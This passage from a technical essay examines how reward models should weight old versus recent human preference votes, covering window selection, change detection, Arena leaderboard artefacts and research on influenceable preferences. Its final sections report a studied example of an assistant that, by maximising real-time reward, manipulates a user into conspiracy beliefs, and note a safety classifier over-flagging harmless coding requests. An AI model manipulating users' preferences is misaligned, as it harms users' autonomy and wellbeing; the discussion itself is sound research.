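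A test set of recent votes has to be small, so it can't reliably separate similar windows. Suppose the developer holds out the last week, which has 700 votes, and picks the window whose estimate of the gap is closer to the test set's own. The test set's estimate has a standard error of 0.076. With both windows ending a week ago, the 28-day estimate is on average 0.035 below the true gap in the test week, and the 56-day estimate is 0.063 below it. The midpoint between these averages is 0.049 below the true gap. Ignoring noise in the two fits, the test set's estimate falls below that midpoint about 26% of the time, and the developer then picks the longer, worse window.

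Reducing this risk to 2.5% would take about 6,400 votes, or two months of data, which would no longer be a recent test set. But the same 700 votes are enough to rule out pooling. The pooled fit is 0.365 too low and the midpoint between it and the 28-day fit is 0.2 too low, so the test picks the pooled fit less than 1% of the time.

A developer can get more test data by testing the windows on every week of the past half-year, each time fitting only to earlier votes. With 26 test weeks, the 28-day window beats the 56-day one almost every time. But the developer learns which window was best on average over those six months, and that may not be the best one now.

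Tian and colleagues' basketball forecasts, which cover 3,690 games over three seasons, are a test of this kind. With their own fitting method, the best kernel width was one season in 2016–17, a tenth of a season in 2017–18 and half a season in 2018–19. Over all three seasons, the widest and narrowest of these differed by only 30 correct predictions. All the widths beat pooling in every season. Validation can therefore quite reliably reject pooling even when it can't settle on a width, and the choice among the good widths hardly matters.

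Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, tune a bandit player's window while the player earns rewards. They divide time into blocks and let a second bandit algorithm pick a window for each block, with the block's total reward as its own reward. Not knowing the variation budget $B$ adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to their regret bound of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For linear rewards in general, the bound depends on the faulty lemma described earlier. A developer with a record of comparisons has an easier task than the player, because the developer can score every window on the same votes.

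### Growing the window until the estimates disagree

Another approach, which needs no test set, compares estimates from windows of different lengths. It goes back to Lepskii's 1991 work on choosing kernel widths. If a longer window gives about the same estimate as a shorter one, the extra data reduces noise without adding noticeable bias. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, opinion has probably moved, and the shorter window is safer.

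Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the newest data point and repeatedly doubles the sample, comparing the estimates from the latest $r$ and $2r$ points each time. If the two estimates differ by no more than four times a bound on the noise at $r$ points, it doubles again, and otherwise it returns $r$. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error is within a constant factor of what the best sample size would guarantee, even though the algorithm doesn't estimate the drift, a task they describe as "often impossible". If there is no drift, the error bound is larger only by a term that grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

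In the running example, with 100 votes a day and a drift of 0.002 a day, doubling from one week gives:

| Window (days) | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error | Average difference from the window half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.006 | 0.076 | 0.076 | – |
| 14 | −0.013 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| 28 | −0.027 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| 56 | −0.055 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| 112 | −0.111 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.056 |

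Each window contains the previous one and is twice as long, so the standard error of the difference between their estimates equals that of the longer window's estimate. The estimates from 28 and 56 days differ by about one standard error, which could easily be chance, while those from 56 and 112 days differ by three. A rule that stops lengthening the window once the difference reaches two standard errors returns 56 days in about 62% of runs, 28 days in 15%, 112 days in 13% and a window shorter than 28 days in the rest.

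The rule stops too late, but its error is systematic. Windows of $W$ and $2W$ days differ by $vW/2$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{s/(2mW)}$. If the rule stops when the difference reaches $c$ standard errors, then

$$\frac{vW}{2} = c\sqrt{\frac{s}{2mW}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = c^{2/3}\Big(\frac{2s}{mv^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The rule therefore gives a window $c^{2/3}$ times the best length, without requiring the drift rate. With $c = 2$ this is 43 days, and doubling from 28 days overshoots it to 56. With a threshold of one standard error, the rule would stop near the best length, but if there were no drift it would also stop by chance at 32% of the doublings.

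A strict threshold makes the rule slow to stop growing the window. If Mazzetto and Upfal's noise bound were as small as the standard error of the shorter window, their factor of four would let the window grow to 112 days, with an error 2.4 times that of a 28-day window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) reduces this problem for categorical data by estimating the noise from the data instead of using a worst-case bound.

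*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) compares each window with every shorter one. It fits a model to each and measures how much worse the longer window's model predicts the shorter window's data. If this gap exceeds a threshold for any shorter window, the method rejects the longer one, and it uses the longest window that passes. The paper calls this rule "expansion until proven guilty". Comparing predictions instead of parameters suits reward models, where quite different coefficients can fit the votes equally well.

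One test of the method used emergency visits in New York City to choose how many nurses a hospital should schedule each week. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. The method cost 3% to 64% less than various benchmarks, so in some cases a simpler rule was nearly as good.

These rules have several weaknesses:

- If opinion jumped two days ago, even the shortest window in the table contains mostly old votes. The comparisons may notice the jump but can't choose a window that excludes the old votes.
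- With no drift and a threshold of two standard errors, the five doublings from 7 to 224 days produce at least one false stop in about a fifth of runs.
- If votes are correlated, the real noise is larger than the formula says. In the earlier case of 50 people casting 20 votes each, a nominal threshold of two standard errors is really 1.2, and each doubling has a 24% chance of a false stop.

### Detecting a change and restarting

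If opinion is stable apart from occasional jumps, the developer can pool all votes since the last jump. This requires detecting jumps, for example by comparing recent votes with earlier ones and discarding the earlier ones if the difference exceeds $c$ standard errors.

Suppose the gap before the jump is known precisely and the jump has size $D$. After $n$ new votes, the new estimate has a standard error of $2/\sqrt n$, so its difference from the old gap typically reaches the threshold of $c$ standard errors when $n = 4c^2/D^2$. With $c = 3$ and 100 votes a day, the delay is less than a day for a jump of 1, nine days for 0.2 and 36 days for 0.1. Until then the estimate mixes old and new opinion. Small jumps take longer to detect, but they also do less harm.

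A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. If the developer tests each day's votes against the past and opinion never changes, a threshold of two standard errors gives about 17 false alarms a year. Three gives about one a year, and four gives one in about 40 years. After each false alarm, the developer discards valid data and is left with an estimate from a single day, with a standard error of 0.2. In simulations by Bong and colleagues, smoothed fits missed some small changes in the rankings, while separate fits for each date missed real changes and produced many false ones.

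Restarting also works poorly under steady drift, which has no change point. Suppose the developer restarts when the newer and older halves of the current data differ by more than three standard errors. In the running example, this typically happens after about 113 days, when the estimate already lags by 56 days. The restart then replaces a badly biased estimate with a noisy one, and the bias starts to build up again.

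A detected change may also have a cause other than a change in preferences. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analyzes more than 100 million movie ratings by Netflix customers from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. The average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004. Koren suggests that better recommendations may have led people to movies they liked more, or that Netflix may have changed the labels on the stars. A detector would flag the jump in either case, but restarting would discard four years of evidence about which movies people liked best.

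In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) restart one preference at a time. Their language-model agent keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. If it brings a user the wrong drink and the user says their favourite has changed, it rewrites that entry and leaves the others alone. They prove that an agent that updates after its first error makes at most one mistake per change, provided its instructions are otherwise unambiguous.

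The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right answer, so a single error is enough to detect a change. One vote in a comparison dataset carries much less information, because if 62% of people prefer a response, about 38% of the votes go against it even when nobody changes their mind.

### Estimating the variance of the drift

A state-space model treats the reward gap as a random walk and the votes as noisy measurements of it. For each candidate value of the step variance $q$, the developer runs the Kalman filter described earlier, which predicts each day's votes from the days before, and keeps the value that makes the actual votes most probable. The earlier formula for a random walk then gives the discount factor.

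Mark Glickman built rating systems for chess on this idea. His Glicko system stores a rating and its uncertainty for each player. The uncertainty grows while the player is inactive, so the first results after a long break move the rating more. Glickman and Hennessy (2015) use the same kind of random walk for competitions such as races (*A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports*). Duffield, Power and Rimella argue for state-space models as a general approach to skill ratings (*A state-space perspective on modelling and inference for online skill rating*).

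Estimating $q$ takes a long record. In the earlier case, where random steps typically add up to 0.73 in a year and there are 100 votes a day, $q$ is about 0.0015. Noise alone gives the difference between two days' readings a variance of 0.08, so daily changes are almost useless for estimating $q$. Monthly averages work better, because the difference between neighbouring months has a variance of about 0.003 from noise and $20q$, or 0.029, from the random steps. A year provides only 11 such differences, so the estimate of $q$ is typically off by about 45%. The best window is proportional to $1/\sqrt q$, so an error of that size makes the window about 17% too short or 35% too long, which adds little error to the reward estimate.

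A larger problem is that the model may be wrong. If opinion drifts steadily by 0.002 a day, a developer who compares weekly averages in this way gets a small $q$ and a discount that matches a 62-day window. Monthly averages give 30 days and quarterly averages give 17. If opinion followed a random walk, all three would give about the same window, so comparing them is a useful check. Huang and Wang warn that a misspecified model can give weight to old data that no longer reflect the present.

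Sudden changes cause a similar failure. After several quiet years, the estimated $q$ is small, so the filter adapts slowly when opinion jumps. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) addresses this by letting the variance of the steps change over time.

A state-space model can also improve its estimates of the past. Coulom's Whole-History Rating does this by refitting every player's entire rating curve as games come in. If an opponent later turns out to have been stronger than estimated, an old win against them counts for more. Whole-History Rating predicted games better than the Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill rating systems, and better than methods that give old games less weight.

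### Drift too small to see

All four approaches must detect the effect of drift in noisy votes, so none can reliably respond to a drift smaller than the noise. A drift that small can still make a shorter window better.

Suppose the gap drifts by 0.0002 a day, or 0.073 a year, a tenth of the rate in the running example. At 100 votes a day, the best window is 126 days, about a third of the record, with a root-mean-square error of 0.022. Pooling the whole year gives an error of 0.038. The most sensitive test for steady drift fits a straight line to the whole year. Its estimate of the year's change has a standard error of 0.036. The true change is only about two standard errors, so a test with a threshold of two standard errors misses it about half the time.

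Pooling stops being best once the total change exceeds about 1.4 pooled standard errors, but by this calculation the change must reach about seven pooled standard errors before a test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Between these values, a developer who waits for evidence of drift will often pool when a shorter window would be more accurate.

The pooled bias of 0.038 does little harm to the estimate, since it amounts to less than one percentage point of votes. It does more harm to the confidence interval, because it is about 3.5 times the standard error. A developer who knows from other sources that opinion on a topic changes can still use a window without seeing the drift in the votes.

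### Modelling the changes instead of forgetting

Koren's study is the strongest evidence against choosing any window or discount. He tried many exponential decay rates on the Netflix ratings, with two kinds of prediction model. Predictions improved as he made the decay slower and were best with no decay, though he doesn't give the scores. The choice of test data doesn't explain this result, since each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings.

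The customers' tastes and their use of the stars changed over the years. But many old preferences persisted, and old ratings helped to predict other customers' ratings by showing which movies appealed to the same people.

Koren therefore kept every rating at full weight and let parts of the model change with time. Each movie's average rating could differ between 30 periods of about ten weeks. Each customer's average could drift gradually and also have a separate value for each day, to account for passing moods and changes in who was using the account. Customers' tastes could change in the same two ways, while movies' characteristics stayed fixed. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error in stars.

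| Model | Ignoring dates | Modelling the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for customers and movies only | 0.9799 | 0.9555 |
| 10 taste factors | 0.9131 | 0.8971 |
| 200 taste factors | 0.8911 | 0.8799 |
| Similarity between movies | 0.9002 | 0.8885 |

The gains are small in absolute terms but large for this dataset, where raising the number of factors from 10 to 200 lowered the error by only about 0.02. The separate daily values helped the simple averages most, which means much of the change was day-to-day fluctuation that a decay over months can't follow.

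The last model in the table, Koren's, predicts a customer's rating of one movie from their ratings of others. An old rating has less influence on the prediction if that customer's tastes change quickly, but the training loss counts every past rating equally. If a customer gave two movies similar ratings in the same week, that is evidence that the movies are alike, even if it happened five years ago. Koren argues that multiplying the loss by a decay factor, as NS-DPO does for comparisons, would waste this evidence.

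The equivalent for a reward model would be to let some coefficients depend on the date and fit all comparisons at full weight. PEARL's error-driven forgetting similarly separates preferences that have changed from those that haven't. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped in Son and colleagues' survey experiment, so a developer probably has to specify which coefficients can change.

Koren's Netflix result depends on having many customers with few ratings each. The average customer gave ratings on only 40 days, so the model relied heavily on patterns that customers shared, and those were mostly stable. Recency weighting helped with the basketball data, which had only 30 teams playing 82 games each per season. Comparisons from the many users of a language model are probably closer to the Netflix case if the aim is to predict each user's preferences. A single reward gap with 100 votes a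 day is closer to the basketball case.

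## When weighting recent data more heavily is the wrong remedy

Koren's Netflix result raises the question of whether a developer should discount old comparisons at all. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People's preferences have changed since they made the older comparisons.
2. The change will last until people use the model trained on the reward.
3. The reward should describe present preferences and not those of another date.

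If all three are true, older comparisons should get less weight, and the formulas for window length apply. If any is false, a shorter window can make the estimate worse.

### Premise 1: the preferences changed

Dated votes show that the results have changed, but not why. The results depend on voters' tastes as well as on who votes, what they ask, which responses they see and how the site collects the votes.

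Suppose 60% of casual users and 30% of programmers prefer response A. For 180 days, casual users cast 80 of the 100 daily votes. Then a programming forum links to the site, and for 20 days each group casts half of the votes. A's daily share falls from 54% to 45%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Pooling all 200 days gives 53%, and a 20-day window gives 45%. The window's estimate is right if the audience will stay half programmers, but the pooled estimate is closer if the product's users are mostly casual.

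A developer who knows which group each voter belongs to can do better than either. Fitting each group's votes from all 200 days separately and averaging the two results equally also gives 45%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The window's standard error is 1.1 points, so it would need about eight times as many votes to match that precision.

A site can also change who votes by changing its rules. In March 2026, Arena limited votes on generated videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Before then, other members of a Discord community could vote too.

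In 2023, Chatbot Arena counted votes for two versions of GPT-4 as votes for one model, although the service had switched from the March version to the June version on 27 June. When LMSYS separated the votes, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that 57% of voters would prefer the older one. A recency-weighted fit to the combined votes would have shown GPT-4 gradually losing 49 points, which would have looked like a change in voters' preferences.

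LMSYS considered three explanations for the difference. The voters or their prompts might have changed after June, the older version might have benefited from never facing the models that arrived later, or people might really prefer it. LMSYS then put the older version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, and its win rates against other models held up. The standard error with that many votes is about 11 points, so a fall of 49 would probably have shown. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a similar change of version, and its two versions scored 1106 and 1112. A general change in voters would probably have opened a gap there too.

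The same test works for a reward model. A developer can show old pairs of responses to current voters and check whether the split of votes has changed. By the earlier calculation for jumps, detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 900 new votes.

Scores can also move because the site changes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, during which the site launched a new interface. Compared with earlier data, the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts had risen, and the share labelled as instruction following had dropped sharply. LMArena attributes most of that drop to a new language model for labelling the prompts. On a small test set, the old labeller found 89% of the true cases, but only 57% of its labels were correct. The new one found 70%, and 89% of its labels were correct. The old labeller therefore applied about 1.6 labels per true case,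 and the new one about 0.8. At those rates, the share would have roughly halved even if users' prompts had not changed.

The new interface also let users continue a conversation after voting, with two newly sampled models that both saw the winning response. About 70% of votes were the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models lost less when the earlier response came from another Gemini model, so part of the drop came from the context. This effect can look like drift in users' taste. If a model leads its rivals by 0.3 in first votes and by 0.1 in later ones, its average lead falls from 0.3 to 0.24 when the share of later votes rises from zero to 30%, even if users' taste stays the same.

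The graphs in LMArena's analysis also fix the score of one old model, Mixtral, at 1114 points, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If Mixtral's popularity fell by 10 points relative to every other model, the graphs would show the other models rising by 10.

LMArena also estimates how much voters reward style, measured by response length and formatting. This estimate reflects taste more directly than the scores do, and it was fairly stable over time. LMArena does list changing preferences among the causes of the score changes but doesn't estimate how much they contributed.

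| What may have changed | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Show the old version to current voters | Give each version its own reward |
| The questions | Compare votes on one kind of question | Fit each kind, then average over the mix expected in use |
| The voters | Compare votes from one group | Fit each group, then average over the expected users |
| The way of collecting votes | Run both ways in the same weeks | Add a term to the fit |
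| The preference | Look for a change when all of the above stay the same | Give recent votes more weight |

Discounting can be defended whether it was preferences or the audience that changed, and Son and colleagues, for example, count a changed audience as preference drift. If the newest votes come from the people, questions and product versions that the reward will be used for, weighting them more heavily corrects for every change at once, including changes that nobody has noticed. Discounting is therefore a reasonable fallback when there is no information about voters or prompts, but only if the newest votes are also the most representative.

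### A cut-off date or a term in the fit

Arena's newest votes in 2026 were less representative than some older ones. In March it began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly sampled models, and it has counted the votes from these battles since May. The battles involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and their votes have the two biases described earlier, towards the model on the left and towards the company whose model wrote the preceding turns.

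One way to write the fit with Arena's two correction terms is

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2,$$

where A is on the left and $z_1$ is 1 for votes from direct chats and 0 otherwise. The value of $z_2$ is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the preceding turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ together with the rewards.

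Recency weighting would have made the company bias worse. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the bias adds 0.3 to a model's log-odds of winning when its company made the preceding turns. If A's company made those turns in 40% of the direct-chat battles between A and B, and B's company did in 10%, A gains 0.09 in log-odds in these votes, or about 16 Elo points. If these new votes make up a tenth of the whole record but half of a recent window, the error is under 2 points with pooling and 8 points with the window.

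The correction terms work because votes with and without each bias arrived in the same weeks. Suppose a single pair has 9,000 old votes and 1,000 new ones, and a constant bias affects half of the new ones. The fit uses the 500 biased votes to estimate the bias and the other 9,500 to estimate the gap, which has a standard error of 0.021. Keeping only the new votes gives a standard error of 0.063 and leaves half of the bias in the estimate. If the bias affected every new vote, the fit could not separate it from a change of opinion on the same date.

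For Claude Fable 5, Arena instead used the 1 July cut-off described earlier in its code, vision, document and search arenas. Arena's changelog gives no reason, but the date matches the model's redeployment. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it after a US government directive on 12 June and redeployed it on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The redeployed version has an additional safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Arena's prompts passed through the same classifier, some votes recorded for Fable 5 were on answers from Opus 4.8.

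Evidence that doesn't depend on voters also suggests that the item changed. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the redeployed model scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June result, while its results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. This pattern fits the code arena best, but it doesn't explain why Arena left out the text leaderboard, which Fable 5 had also joined in June.

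A cut-off makes sense for a change like this, because the date is known and nobody can use the June version any more. But one cut-off may not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining another classifier to block far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* had warned while the model was offline that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so any score taken with them on describes a system that may change.

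Recording which model wrote each answer would avoid the need for a new cut-off after each retuning. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, so the information exists. Votes on Fable 5's own answers would stay valid as long as the underlying model stayed the same. After each retuning, the site could combine them with the votes on Opus 4.8's answers, using the new blocking rate to weight the two sets.

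### Premise 2: the change will last

A shift in opinion may be temporary. A news story, for example, can make people want more cautious answers for a week or two. A reward estimated from a short window of data will reflect that shift, and a model trained on it may reach users after the shift has passed.

Suppose the gap fluctuates around a stable level of 0.2, which means that 55% of people prefer A. Each day's deviation from this level is 0.9 times the previous day's deviation plus a random change, so a deviation halves in about a week on average. Its standard deviation is 0.3, and support for A is therefore usually between 48% and 62%. With 100 votes a day for a year, the root-mean-square error depends on what the developer wants to estimate:

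| Window (days) | Error for the stable level | Error for today's gap | Error for the gap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 27 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 365 (pooled) | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The three-day window estimates today's gap best and the stable level worst. It favours B, the response that fewer people prefer in the long run, in about a quarter of runs, while the pooled estimate does so in fewer than one in 500. A longer record would improve the pooled estimate, but more votes per day would hardly help, because most of the estimate's error comes from the fluctuations rather than from noise in the votes.

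Under a random walk, the best weights were the same for every release date. Here they aren't. Ignoring noise in the estimates, the best forecast of the gap $k$ days ahead is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{long}} + 0.9^k\,(\hat\Delta_{\text{now}} - \hat\Delta_{\text{long}}),$$

where $\hat\Delta_{\text{long}}$ comes from the whole record and $\hat\Delta_{\text{now}}$ from a short window. The forecast keeps 48% of today's deviation after a week, 4% after a month and practically none after three months.

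One argument for a short window is that some changes last, and a temporary change looks the same as a lasting one at first. A developer can tell them apart by measuring how much the gap changes over longer and longer intervals. In the example, the variance of the change is 0.018 over one day, 0.17 over 30 days and 0.18 over 90 days, so it levels off, as it does when changes are temporary. If the changes lasted, as in a random walk with the same daily variance, it would reach 0.54 after 30 days and 1.62 after 90. This test needs a record many times longer than a typical fluctuation, so a developer with only two months of votes can't do it reliably.

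The delay before use also matters. A service that refits its reward every day and acts on it immediately benefits from following a temporary change, because the three-day window estimates today's gap with half the error of the pooled estimate. The second premise matters most for models that take months to train and then serve people for a year.

### Premise 3: the present is the date to serve

Even if a change is real and lasting, the developer still has to choose whose preferences the reward should describe. There are at least three possible targets, and each suits a different estimator:

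- The current preference calls for a window or discount matched to the drift rate, or a fitted trend if the drift is steady.
- The average over the record is the right target for describing a period, such as which models people preferred in 2025. Pooling estimates it, although the developer should weight every day equally if the number of votes varied.
- The lasting preference is the stable level behind any fluctuations. A long average estimates it, but if opinion has changed for good, the average should start after that change.

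"Lasting" can also mean the preference people would keep after thinking it over. No weighting of quick votes can recover this, so the developer would need different data, for example from people who judge the same pair again after reading the arguments for both sides.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the choice of target formally. In their model, a person's evaluation of what an assistant does depends on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state changes over time, and the assistant's actions can change it. An objective has to specify which of the person's states evaluates each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, of which these five differ mainly in that choice:

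| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
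| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to say which state is correct |

The other three put limits on the assistant. One maximises real-time reward but forbids any influence on preferences, and another looks only one step ahead. The last requires that the person, in every state they could reach, would prefer the assistant's behaviour to its doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. In several of their examples, only doing nothing meets the last requirement.

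Within this scheme, Son and colleagues call their discounted fit most similar to the privileged reward, because they treat present preferences as the most important, and to the initial reward, because future users will use a model that fits preferences from their past. Giving present preferences the most importance is a value choice, which they assume in their theorem and experiments without testing it. The mismatch with future users comes from the delay between training and use, which discounting can't remove.

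The case for using current preferences is that people learn, and that current users are the ones affected by the assistant's answers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward is fitted to a user, Charlie, when he first signs up. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, although he might have come to question them later. A reward pooled over a long record has a milder form of the same fault.

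One reason to favour earlier preferences is that people sometimes make a decision precisely because they expect to waver. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. A reward that follows her latest request gives no weight to the purpose of the first one. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) for a view similar to the initial reward. They count Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as a privileged reward. Supporters of this kind of view can grant that old votes are no better than new ones, since a quick vote on either date may differ from a considered judgement.

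Neither side is right in every case. There is a reason to honour a promise like Alice's that doesn't apply to an old opinion about formatting, so a developer could reasonably keep explicit standing instructions at full weight and discount ordinary comparisons. If the pooled and recent fits both favour A, the choice of date matters less, because the trained model will lean towards A either way, though by different amounts. The choice is harder when the estimates have opposite signs, and a developer can list those cases before deciding.

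### When the assistant caused the change

People who read an assistant's answers every day may come to prefer answers like them. The newest votes then partly reflect the assistant's own effect on its users, and a shorter lag makes the reward follow this effect sooner. The argument for discounting older votes depends on preferences changing for reasons outside the system.

In a simple model, pooling slows the feedback between the assistant's answers and people's preferences but doesn't stop it. Suppose that the assistant gives the favoured response more often and people get used to it, so that each day the true gap grows by 1% of the estimated gap. The gap starts at 0.02, almost an even split, and the votes contain no noise. After a year it is 0.76 if the estimate has no lag, about 0.52 with a 27-day window and 0.19 with pooling since launch. Support for the response rises from 50.5% to 68%,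 63% and 55% respectively.

The window also discards evidence of what people thought before they used the assistant, because after 27 days it contains only votes from people who have already used it. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not undo a change in preferences, because people may ask for more of what they have come to like. In their example, an assistant can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100 each time. An assistant that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps therefore converts him. A reward fitted afterwards to Bob's recent votes would support showing him more.

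Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how preferences develop with the assistant to how they would develop if it did nothing. A developer could approximate this by also collecting comparisons from people who don't use the assistant. If opinion moves equally in both groups, the assistant is probably not the cause, and discounting older data is no riskier than usual. If opinion moves only among users, the developer can fit the reward to the comparisons from non-users, which is close to the natural shifts objective. The two groups must be similar to begin with, and non-users may still pick up opinions from users.

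Some of an assistant's influence on its users is intended. A student who has worked with a good tutor may come to prefer rigorous explanations to easy ones, and the later preference is the better guide. Carroll and colleagues show that Bob's example can be retold so that the influence seems desirable, while the mathematics stays the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the dates and counts of votes whether to follow a change that the assistant caused. The developer also needs to know how the assistant changed people's minds and whether they would have agreed to it beforehand.
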